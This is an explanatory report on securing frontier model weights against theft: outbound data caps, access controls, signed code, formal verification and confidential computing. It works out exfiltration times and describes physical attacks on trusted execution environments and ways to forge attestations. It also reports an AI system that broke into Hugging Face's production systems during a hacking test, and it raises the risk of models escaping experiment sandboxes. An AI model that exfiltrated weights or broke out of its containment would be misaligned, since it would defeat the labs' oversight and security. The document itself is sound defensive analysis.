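
A lab can set a cap by working backwards from how long a theft should take. For a theft of the 1 TB model to take at least two years, even with 16-fold compression and no detection, the cap has to be about 86 MB a day, or 43 million tokens. Split among 1,000 researchers, that is 43,000 tokens each a day, which is enough for reading answers but not for running AI agents outside the enclave.

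If the lab trusts its checks to keep hidden data to 1% of the output, it can raise the cap a hundredfold, to 4.3 billion tokens a day, which restores most of the productivity lost to the lower cap. But the protection then depends on the checks, and an attacker who disables them can steal the weights in about a week. A lab facing OC5 attackers should probably set the cap as if the checks didn't exist, and count any delay they cause as extra protection.

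The SL5 Task Force suggests several ways to work within a low cap. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can go inside the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count toward the cap. The enclave can also combine results before sending them out, or send only the model's final answer without its written reasoning. The strongest model could even send out just a high-level plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out.

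These suggestions reduce traffic but are less convenient. Researchers outside the enclave couldn't read the reasoning behind an answer, for example, so any safety monitoring that depends on that reasoning would have to run inside.

The cap also has to apply to each enclave separately. A fleet that produces 1 trillion tokens a day sends out 2 TB, so under a single fleet-wide limit a thief could take the full 1 TB of weights in half a day, or a copy compressed 16-fold in 45 minutes. If the lab splits the fleet into 1,000 enclaves that each produce a billion tokens a day, a thief who breaks into one would again need 500 days, or 31 with compression.

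A thief who breaks into all 1,000 enclaves can take a different thousandth of the weights from each and again needs only half a day. Rinberg and colleagues give a similar example with 10,000 servers. Separate caps therefore help only to the extent that breaking into one enclave doesn't give access to the others, which is hard to ensure if they all run the same software and share its flaws. Every copy of the weights also needs a cap, because a thief could otherwise steal the weights from an uncapped copy.

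### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has publicly described its use of outbound limits since May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers more than 100 new security controls and calls the limits "preliminary" and experimental. Anthropic says it aims to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who has broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. The report also describes the limits as preparation for moving the weights to air-gapped networks if that becomes necessary.

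Limiting outbound data helped Anthropic even before the limits were low enough to stop a theft. To set them, Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it credits this with improving its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This mapping probably also accounts for much of the cost. A device that slows down a connection is fairly simple, but a large company has many connections, and each may carry backups, logs or test results that somebody depends on.

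In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again listed the limits among its main controls and said they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Its protections still didn't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques. The limits were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's next report by the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten listed controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the outbound limits have exceptions. Nor can they work out how long a theft would take, because Anthropic hasn't published the rate they allow.

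Anthropic is also trying out the kind of checking that Rinberg and colleagues proposed (one of them works there). In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, the company reported a prototype that runs on real customer traffic and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic added digital signatures to all of its internal token traffic, and these have already caught one rare and harmless fault. The prototype shows that the method can run outside a laboratory, but the update doesn't include a detection rate or how much computing the checks use.

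None of these documents gives a cost for the outbound limits. The closest figure is that 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles in May 2025, but that covers the whole security programme. The October update says that Anthropic has built prototype isolated environments and is running workloads in them to measure how much they slow people down, but it gives no results yet. In May 2026 the company had said that early discussions left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

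### Where the cap fails

A cap on outbound data protects only large assets. Under a cap of 2 GB a day, an attacker could steal a 10 GB model in five days, or in under eight hours after compressing it 16-fold. Encryption keys and research ideas are too small for a cap to protect. The SL5 draft acknowledges the problem for models and requires other controls if the weights are not much larger than the output.

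Large legitimate outputs cause the same difficulty from the other side. Brown and colleagues modelled a theft from a public service running a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 TB. In their scenario, the thief controls up to 200,000 user accounts and can use up to 10% of the data sent to them. Putting these upper limits into their formula gives very different times for different kinds of output:

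| What each user receives per day | Time to steal the full weights | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Allowing each user one image per day speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the compression does. So the most important decision about a cap may be which kinds of output have to pass through it. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model behind a low limit and producing images and voice on separate servers, so that only text has to leave the protected machines. This works only if the images and voice come from separate, less sensitive models rather than from the protected model itself.

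Training across several sites is even harder to combine with a cap. In ordinary training, the sites keep exchanging updates about as large as the model, and a single 1 TB update would take 500 days at 2 GB a day. The SL5 draft bans direct network connections between weight enclaves and speculatively suggests that the sites could instead synchronise once a day by delivering encrypted disks. The disks would need careful handling, because a thief who stole one would need only the key to decrypt it, and a key is small enough to send out almost instantly under even a tight cap.

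Finally, a cap limits only data sent over the network. Someone could still carry data out by hand, and a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Brown and colleagues' analysis excludes anyone who could carry out a drive, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft. Neither a cap nor a check on the answers stops a rival from training an imitation on the model's genuine answers.

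In the earlier three-route example, a cap on outbound data that made remote intrusion and hardware tampering ten times less likely to succeed would still leave a 34% chance of theft. Almost all of that risk would come from insiders who could walk out with a drive.

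## Which access and software measures come cheapest?

An insider must copy the weights onto a drive before carrying them out on it. Several measures make that copying harder without new buildings or chips, and most of them belong to SL2 and SL3. Hardware login keys and a search for stray copies of the weights cost the least. Narrow interfaces to the weights probably prevent more thefts, but they change how researchers work every day. The evidence for all of these measures is mainly expert judgement and records of past break-ins, so any ranking is rough.

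### Stray copies and stolen logins

A lab can't guard a copy of the weights that it doesn't know about. A researcher may copy the files to another server for an experiment and forget to delete them. An intruder who finds that server can steal the weights without getting past the main store's defences. RAND therefore asks labs at SL2 either to block such copies technically or to search the network for them regularly. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and staff can't create another copy themselves. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve any new copy, such as one for a new data centre.

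Centralising the copies helps against remote intruders, insiders and mistakes. RAND cites a 2023 incident in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Finding the existing copies should be cheap because few other files on a network are as large as a frontier model, although an insider could hide a copy by splitting or encrypting it. Inconvenience is the larger drawback, since experiments have to run where the weights are. A lab should still take this step first, because monitoring, approval rules and an outbound cap protect only the copies they cover. RAND calls centralisation a prerequisite for many other controls.

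Hardware login keys are small devices that employees touch to prove who they are. A key responds only to the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. RAND cites a 2022 report that the Lapsus$ group and the hackers behind the SolarWinds attack both got past weaker forms of two-step login by sending approval requests to an employee's phone until the employee accepted one. Even at $50 a key, two keys for each of 5,000 employees would cost only $500,000.

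A security key offers little protection once an attacker controls the employee's computer, because the attacker can wait for the employee to log in. RAND's SL2 benchmark limits this by requiring a new touch of the key for every sensitive action, or at least for any taken more than about 60 seconds after the last touch. The rule covers direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and settings that affect security. The repeated touches would annoy people who do such work all day, which is another reason to limit how many people do it.

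### Fewer people, and two of them for anything sensitive

If each of n people with access has a chance p of stealing the weights or losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses 0.1% for p, which is an invented value, and assumes that the people are independent. The last column shows the chance that at least two do, which is what a thief needs if every sensitive action takes two people.

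| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 helps more than adding a second approver for all 1,000. The two measures also work better together, because a second approver reduces the risk by a bit more than half among 1,000 people but about a hundredfold among 20.

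At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Permissions would expire unless someone renewed them, and no outside service would get access. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access, but RAND argues that better interfaces make the disagreement matter less, because people who lose direct access can still do most of their work.

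Two-person approval has to cover the security software as well as the weights, or one engineer could quietly change the code that enforces the rule. RAND warns about ways around the approval step, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the underlying files. The SL5 Task Force requires two people for operations on the protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, one of the two must be a specially vetted custodian. Labs can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a secret between the two people, so that neither can act alone.

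Having a second person check sensitive changes mostly costs staff time. If a lab makes 200 such changes a week and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take 33 hours, or nearly one full-time engineer. Waiting for approval probably costs more, especially if a security reviewer also has to approve the change, as RAND recommends. A busy approver may also approve changes without reading them, in which case the lab gets the delay without much protection.

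The table is too optimistic about a state attacker, because the two people aren't really independent. Recruiting one custodian can help a spy identify another. If both approvers' laptops have the same flaw, one break-in method may work on both. NIST, whose control the SL5 Task Force adapted, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. Requiring approvers to touch a hardware key for each approval would help against the shared flaw, though malware could still show an approver a harmless request while submitting a different one.

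### Interfaces that answer without exposing the weights

Two-person approval would be too slow for ordinary research. At SL3, RAND instead recommends removing direct read access, even from authorised users, and offers three replacements.

| Interface | What a researcher can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Call a short list of functions that the security team has checked | Every new kind of experiment may need another review |
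| Output quota | Run any code next to the weights, but take out only a little data | Many quotas together can add up to a whole model |
| Isolated room | Run any code and see all of the output, but take no device in or out | Expensive and hard to extend to many people |

The simplest reviewed function accepts text and returns the model's answer. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, needs more than that, and RAND suggests two functions for it. One runs data forward through the model and returns the results of the final layer. The other takes corrections to those results and works them backwards through the model to the input. Researchers can do a lot with these two functions without reading the weights.

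The review is difficult because reviewers have to consider what millions of calls could reveal together. If a function returns a single weight, a thief can copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. In a less obvious example from RAND, researchers supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors, and an engineer can write one whose score reveals a weight. RAND's SL3 also includes monitoring for unusual numbers of queries across many accounts.

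The output quota is more flexible, but it protects the weights less as more people have one. RAND's example is 1 GB per researcher per month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than five years to take the 1 TB model used earlier, even after compressing it 16-fold to 62.5 GB. RAND also suggests limiting the number of accounts, for example to 50. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take the compressed model in about 38 days.

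Another of RAND's examples limits the server's total output to 400 KB an hour, so the same theft would take almost 18 years. But 50 researchers sharing that limit would each get only about 6 MB a month, or around a million words of text. That is plenty for reading results but very little for studying the model's internal activity. A lab that expects a dishonest employee could choose the personal quotas, but one that expects a state to take over its network needs the shared limit.

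RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows fit none of the three interfaces, because popular tools for debugging and interpretability give full access to the weights. Interpretability is research into how a model works inside, and much of it aims to make models safer. Labs would have to rebuild those tools or move the work into isolated rooms, so safety researchers might bear a large share of the burden. This may be why access control and interface hardening scored low on tractability in the 2025 expert survey.

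### Why SL3 is about the attack surface

A system's attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit, including programs, accounts and devices. The measures described so far all reduce it. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". RAND makes reducing the attack surface the main theme of SL3 because that level has to stop attackers with unexpected advantages. They may work for the lab, know of unreported flaws, or have studied the system for longer than its developers have. Fixing known flaws doesn't stop such an attacker, whereas removing a program also removes its undiscovered flaws.

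Even heavily used security software has many serious flaws. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic. Attackers also don't need to start near the weights. The 2022 breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's vendor had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

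The formula for people also applies to programs. Suppose each program an attacker can reach has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker knows how to use. The attacker then has a 63% chance of getting in if there are 100 such programs, and just under 10% if there are ten. Real flaws aren't independent, and some programs are far riskier than others, but the example shows why deleting software can help more than checking it.

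RAND's SL3 benchmark limits the code that touches the weights to simple forms of access and as little outside software as possible. The lab keeps a protected master copy of the security software and frequently compares the running versions with it to catch tampering and accidental changes. At SL4, the lab removes so much code that people can check most of what remains by hand, which RAND says requires significantly bigger compromises on productivity.

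Deleting an unused program costs almost nothing. Removing one that researchers rely on costs much more, and AI research uses a lot of outside code. In December 2022, attackers planted malicious code in a component that came with test versions of PyTorch, one of the most popular tools for building AI models. To avoid this kind of attack, a lab has to strip such tools down to the parts it needs and maintain its own version. That requires skilled engineers, but not a new building or years of waiting for a chip maker.

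### Signed code in the enclave, experiments outside

The SL5 Task Force's draft takes the same idea further by requiring machines inside a weight enclave to refuse any code that the lab hasn't tested and signed. To sign a program, the lab uses a secret key to compute a signature that matches only that exact file. Changing a single character makes the signature invalid, so an intruder without the key can't run a copying tool or an altered version of an approved program. The rule covers even the small programs that run on the AI chips.

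The draft bans interactive coding in the enclave for the same reason. Researchers often type a few lines, run them immediately and then decide what to try next. The lab can't review and sign lines that the researcher hasn't written yet. If the lab made an exception, a dishonest researcher or a hacker who had taken over a researcher's session could type a command that copies the weights.

The task force allows code that hasn't passed full human review to run outside the enclaves but within the air-gapped SL5 network. Its main example is an AI model that designs and runs research experiments. People couldn't review all the code it produces without losing most of the speed that makes it valuable. The experiments run on isolated machines with few privileges and no direct access to the weights, so malicious code there would still have to break into an enclave and get the weights out despite the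 enclave's outbound cap.

This arrangement does little to slow work that only needs the model's answers. It slows training, fine-tuning and interpretability much more, and the draft places all three inside the enclaves. A researcher who now tries ten ideas in an afternoon might manage one a day if each has to be tested and signed. Labs could recover some of that time by developing tools outside the enclave on smaller, less sensitive models and bringing in only the finished version.

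A signature shows who approved a program, but not that the program is safe. Attackers can steal the signing key, as they repeatedly did to Microsoft according to a 2023 report that RAND cites. They can also try to fool the reviewer, for example by planting text in the code that misleads an AI reviewer, a risk the SL5 Task Force mentions. Two-person control of the signing key is cheap and helps against key theft. To guard against planted text, a lab can keep human reviewers for the small amount of code that enters an enclave.

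Attackers may also be able to combine approved operations in an unapproved way, which is a harder problem. For example, one signed operation might read part of the weights and another might send out a result, though neither would leak anything when used as intended. The task force suggests having the chips check that operations run in an approved order, or merging several operations into one program that the lab has verified as a whole. It lists as an open question whether either approach works for everyday training and research.

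### What AI has done to the price of a proof

Engineers can formally verify such a program by producing a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that it has a stated property. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests can try only some. The work used to be so expensive that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, which is $6 million for one component at an assumed $300,000 per person-year. Engineers also have to update the proof when they change the code.

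AI can now write many of these proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). A computer checks each step, so nobody has to read them all.

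EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 test programs, or about two per library. These come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. For any input under 64 MB, each test program finishes without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory error. Attackers often use memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, to run their own code.

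The proofs don't show that the libraries give correct answers, and they don't cover code that the test programs never reach. They also assume a simplified model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design much rarer in data centres than x86. The seL4 proof went much further by showing that the kernel behaves as its specification describes. Comparing 123 libraries with 20 person-years therefore isn't like for like, though the cost of verification has clearly fallen a lot.

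Work on x86 has also begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program of a common type on x86. The team used AI models with expert guidance and worked from the finished machine code, so the proof holds even if the compiler that produced the code has a bug. That matters at SL5, where a lab has to consider that someone may have tampered with its tools.

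A lab still has to decide what to prove. RAND's leaky function, which returns a single weight, could pass a proof that it never crashes, because it does exactly what its author intended. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the hard part becomes stating the right property and modelling the system accurately. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026) is similarly cautious in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, noting that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

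A lab can't prove that its interface reveals nothing about the model weights, because every answer depends on them. It could try to prove narrower properties, such as that the interface never sends more than a set amount of data, that it accepts only the listed requests, or that the enclave never runs unsigned code.

These are properties of fairly small programs, where verification seems most likely to be worth the effort. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk bet, though it still takes considerable resources, and recommends other measures for larger ones. A lab that has already reduced its attack surface has less code left to verify. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for SL5 sites that run finished models, uses formally verified protocols to pass data between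 separate parts of the system.

Experts placed formal verification of security properties ninth in importance out of 68 projects in the July 2026 ranking by Gekker and colleagues. One of the ranking's authors co-founded a company whose products fit that recommendation. The ranking predates the October results, so its estimate of the effort may already be too high.

### Attacks have become cheaper too

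The AI that writes proofs can also find flaws for attackers. Anthropic says AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software, and that standard defences are no longer sufficient. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an Anthropic manager used a couple of short prompts to get 16 sets of fixes for bugs in one of the company's tools. An attacker with access to the same code could have used a similar method to look for ways in.

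In the example with 100 programs, suppose AI raises the chance that an attacker has a usable flaw in each program from 1% to 5%. The chance of a break-in rises from 63% to over 99%. For a lab with only ten programs, it rises from just under 10% to 40%, and the lab would have to cut down to two programs to return to its earlier risk. Cheaper attacks therefore make a small attack surface more valuable, but a lab has to cut further to get the same protection.

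Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws, but an attacker needs only one flaw they have missed, and each fix takes time to install. RAND's 2024 SL3 benchmark gives labs two days to install critical updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems. If an attacker can use AI to turn a published fix into a working attack within hours, a week is too long. Installing updates faster costs little but causes more outages. In an enclave, it also conflicts with the rule that all code must pass testing before the lab signs it, so labs need a fast route for urgent fixes that still requires two people.

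AI systems can also carry out break-ins themselves. In summer 2026, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking abilities and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, OpenAI did not realise that its own test was responsible until five days after Hugging Face had spotted and stopped the break-in.

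That case is relevant to the SL5 draft's decision to let AI models run unreviewed experiments outside the enclaves. The experiments are safe only if the closed-off machines contain them, and a model with strong hacking skills may try to break out even without an outside attacker. The enclave and the air gap would still separate such a model from the internet. A lab that adopts the looser rule for experiments before building those barriers would rely mainly on the closed-off machines, so it should test them as thoroughly as it tests the interface to the weights.

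## What does secure hardware add, and at what price?

A lab has to decrypt its weights to run a model, and an ordinary server holds the decrypted weights in memory, where anyone who takes over the operating system can copy them. Confidential computing, part of RAND's SL4 benchmark, prevents this by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected area of the hardware. Several AI chips already support it, and on a recent one it can reduce a server's output by as little as 1% to 3%. But chip makers didn't design it to withstand an attacker who can open the server, and fixing that will take years of hardware development.

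### From encrypted file to encrypted answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab can run a model this way:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key in a key management system, a service that guards keys and controls who can use them.
2. A server starts a small program inside its protected area, which engineers call a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program.
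3. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the fingerprint and a new public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the protected area can decrypt it.
4. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If both are correct, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it to the server.
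5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the AI chips over an encrypted link.
6. Users' prompts arrive encrypted, and the answers leave encrypted.

The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because they are useless without the key. The program that loads them contains no secrets and works for many models, so it rarely has to change. That makes it a good candidate for careful review and perhaps for formal verification.

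The protection depends heavily on where the lab keeps the key. Cloud providers' own key management systems are the most convenient, because some can already check attestations. But an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account could edit the access rules and have the system decrypt the weights, without breaking into a protected area. For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends that the protected area generate the key itself and never release it. This is harder to build, partly because some protected areas have no permanent storage. Using a cloud provider's system adds the same computing overhead but gives much less protection.

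### Who it keeps out

With secure hardware, an attacker who controls the server's operating system, or the software that divides the server among customers, sees only encrypted data, and so do the cloud company's administrators. This protection is most valuable when a lab rents its machines, because the lab can't vet another company's staff.

Attestation shows which program is running, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, notes that the program may still have a flaw that leaks the weights. An attacker could also tamper with the computer that builds the program, so that the lab approves a malicious version. To catch this, two parties can build the program separately from the same source code and check that the results are identical. Making builds exactly repeatable takes some engineering but no special hardware.

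Protecting the running model doesn't help if a thief can steal an unencrypted copy from somewhere else. A lab that trains its model on ordinary servers has an unencrypted copy before it has an encrypted one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready, or training inside a protected area from the start. Confidential computing also doesn't stop attackers from training an imitation on the model's answers.

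The lab also has to trust the chip maker, because the scheme depends on the maker's firmware and signing keys. The other big exception is physical access. When a cloud company owns the servers, the lab no longer has to trust the company's administrators, but it still has to trust the technicians who can touch the machines.

### Which chips have it

Confidential computing began on host processors, the general-purpose chips that run a server. According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, extending it to AI chips became possible only in 2023. Gekker and colleagues advise labs to use hardware that is already available, and list Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300 combined with AMD's protected host processors, and Amazon's Nitro and Trainium. Google rents out H100s with confidential computing switched on. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt traffic between AI chips in the same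 server.

Among these products, Nvidia's chips can decrypt and protect data themselves. A lab can also connect an AI chip without such features to the host processor's protected area, but data then travels between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this second approach isn't fully secure.

Jang points out that a lab running the same model on several makers' chips is only as secure as the weakest chip. Its key management system also needs separate, carefully tested code to check each maker's attestations, because the makers have no common format.

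### What it costs to run

The best recent measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on one server with eight Blackwell B200 chips, with the protection on and then off. They work for Confidential.ai, which is independent of Nvidia but presumably benefits if the technology seems to reduce performance only slightly.

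Two other teams tested single H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two small models on Google's cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied a server that keeps swapping models in and out of memory. The papers calculate overhead differently, so the table shows their results as the share of normal output lost.

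| Chip and workload | Output lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, adapted software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, adapted software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, adapted software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, short answers (256 tokens) | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–12% | Asad and Grunseid |
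| Eight B200s, training with 8-bit numbers | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One H100, steady stream of requests | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, constant model swapping | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

Software accounts for almost all of the difference between 39% and under 1%. Normally, an AI chip starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied back to the host processor. With the protection on, standard software makes the chip wait for each copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a background process, which removed nearly all of the loss, though one workload with long prompts and long answers still lost 6.5%. As of June 2026, the popular programs for running models did not include this change by default.

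Handing work to the chip also takes about 12 microseconds longer each time, because the host has to encrypt every instruction. One popular program did this about 185 times in each step that produced new tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it reduced the slowdown from 2.4-fold to 4%.

At Epoch AI's rate, a 35% loss across a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $3 billion a year, while a 3% loss would cost about $255 million. Reducing the loss from 35% to 3% would probably take a few engineers' work, and few security measures offer such a large saving for that effort. A lab therefore shouldn't reject confidential computing because a first trial goes badly.

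Encrypting the traffic between AI chips slows those links by 10% to 18%, and software can't remove this slowdown. The effect on users depends on how much data the chips exchange. They exchange a lot while reading a prompt and relatively little while writing the answer, so the overall slowdown fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048. A lab whose models mostly write long chains of reasoning should therefore be near the low end of that range.

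Wang and colleagues at Mozilla are more cautious and recommend 15% to 25% spare capacity for similar H100 servers. Their larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so a lab that tests only under light load could buy too few chips. They didn't trace the cause of the slowdown, and some of it may come from the same avoidable software problems.

Loading a model onto a protected chip is much slower, which explains the poor result for swapping. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB per second from the host to a protected chip, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. At those rates, eight chips loading a 1 TB model in parallel would need 36 seconds instead of about 2.4. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for days, but it significantly slows a service that keeps changing models.

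### Why training is the harder case

Chips exchange far more data in training than in answering questions. A 12% performance loss across a gigawatt of chips would cost about $1 billion a year, and that figure covers only the traffic within a single server. Frontier training runs use many servers, and their chips normally send data straight to the network hardware. Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips blocks this direct path, so the data has to pass through the host processor on each side, over the slower encrypted link.

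Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much performance this detour loses. For a large training run, the loss could easily exceed the 10% to 12% lost within a server. A newer standard for connecting devices securely would let the chip and the network hardware exchange data directly again, but it needs hardware and drivers that their system didn't have.

Engineers also lose some of their tools in protected mode. Nvidia disables detailed performance profiling and precise timers because an attacker could use them to work out secret data. Engineers who tune training software rely on these tools, so they would probably have to do much of that work on unprotected machines with less sensitive models. None of the percentages include the effect of losing these tools.

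### Where current chips fall short of SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants AI chips to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the wires between chips or physically attacks the hardware. Its draft requires each chip to have its own secure identity and key storage, run only signed code, encrypt its links to other chips and block the host from reading its memory. Blackwell's encrypted links address the third of these requirements. The draft lists three gaps in current products.

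Blackwell relies on the host processor's protected area to isolate the chip's memory and check its code. If an attacker breaks the host processor's protection, the AI chip's protection may fail too. A lab therefore depends on two complicated products, usually from different companies. The task force wants the AI chip to isolate its memory and check its code itself, so that the host only passes along data it can't read.

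Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. This is a problem for SL4 as well as SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's conditions, the protected area must include defenses against physical attacks, so a chip whose maker excludes them can't meet that condition by itself.

An attacker may still be able to leak the weights by combining approved operations. The task force suggests two remedies. Merging operations into larger verified programs avoids waiting for a chip maker but may make the software more complicated. Having the chip check the order of operations needs the chip maker's support. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows how this second remedy could work. Its AI chip also controls its own memory, so it doesn't depend on the host. The task force isn't sure that chips meeting all its requirements will be available in time.

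### Breaking the protection for under $1,000

Physical attacks used to look too expensive for most attackers. An earlier study found that the equipment needed to spy on a server's memory cost around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers showed in October 2025 that hobbyists could do it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

The attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. The attack works because Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. By matching repeated patterns, researchers recovered the secret key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestations. They also extracted secret keys from a protected program on AMD's latest server processors.

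Intel's older protection for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack because the encryption changed with every write. Intel gave that up in its server chips so that it could protect 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the problem on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from such attacks, also says that a fix requires new hardware.

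Neither company treats this as a flaw it has to fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures for the same reason. This position is consistent, since both companies excluded physical attacks from the start, but it leaves their customers to deal with the risk.

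Inside a lab's own data centre, the attack is harder than you would expect from its price, because the attacker has to reach the server and also take over its operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the attack itself as taking only three minutes. Guards and locked racks help a lot against criminals, but an OC5 attacker might recruit a technician or plant the device before the server arrives.

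The stolen key creates a different problem, because the attacker can use it far from the machine it came from. Someone could buy a server, extract its key at home and forge attestations for a machine with no protection. If a lab's key management system accepted any genuine Intel processor, it might send the weights' key to the attacker. Chuang and colleagues showed that this danger extends to AI chips by using an attestation from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running workloads with no protection. This attack results from Blackwell's first gap, its dependence on the host processor.

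A lab can fix most of this weakness by releasing keys only to processors on a list of its own machines. An attacker would then have to extract a key from one of those machines, which would again require physical access. The list should cost very little, because a lab already knows which servers it owns. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects outside the AI industry are now adopting such lists, along with checks that a processor is in a secure data centre.

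The lab also has to remove older chips from the list. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's first processors with the current form of protection. The attack extracts the root secret behind the chips' attestations using only software, so an attacker doesn't have to open the server. With that secret, an attacker could presumably forge proof that an outdated chip has the latest security updates. Replacing old servers costs money, but AI labs replace much of their hardware every few years anyway.

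Some physical attacks don't involve touching the machine. *Kraken* (2026) reports the first proof of concept for picking up, from a distance, electromagnetic signals from a consumer graphics card running a language model. The method can't currently copy a frontier model, which has far too many weights. A small set of changed weights, such as some fine-tuning methods produce, would be an easier target. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the signals come from the chip while it works on decrypted data.

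### The secure weight module

Even the best confidential computing setup depends on dozens of components, including an operating system and drivers, and a flaw in any one of them may expose the weights. A secure weight module would replace them with a single tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, runs the model and accepts only a few fixed requests. It would have no general-purpose instructions, so an attacker who controlled every system around it would still have no command for copying the weights.

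Gekker and colleagues suggest dividing the chip's memory in two. One part would hold the weights, which the lab could write only once, and the other would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits between the two would let the chip use the weights in calculations but not move them to the second part. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. Such a chip would be much simpler than an ordinary AI chip, and engineers might be able to prove its most important security properties.

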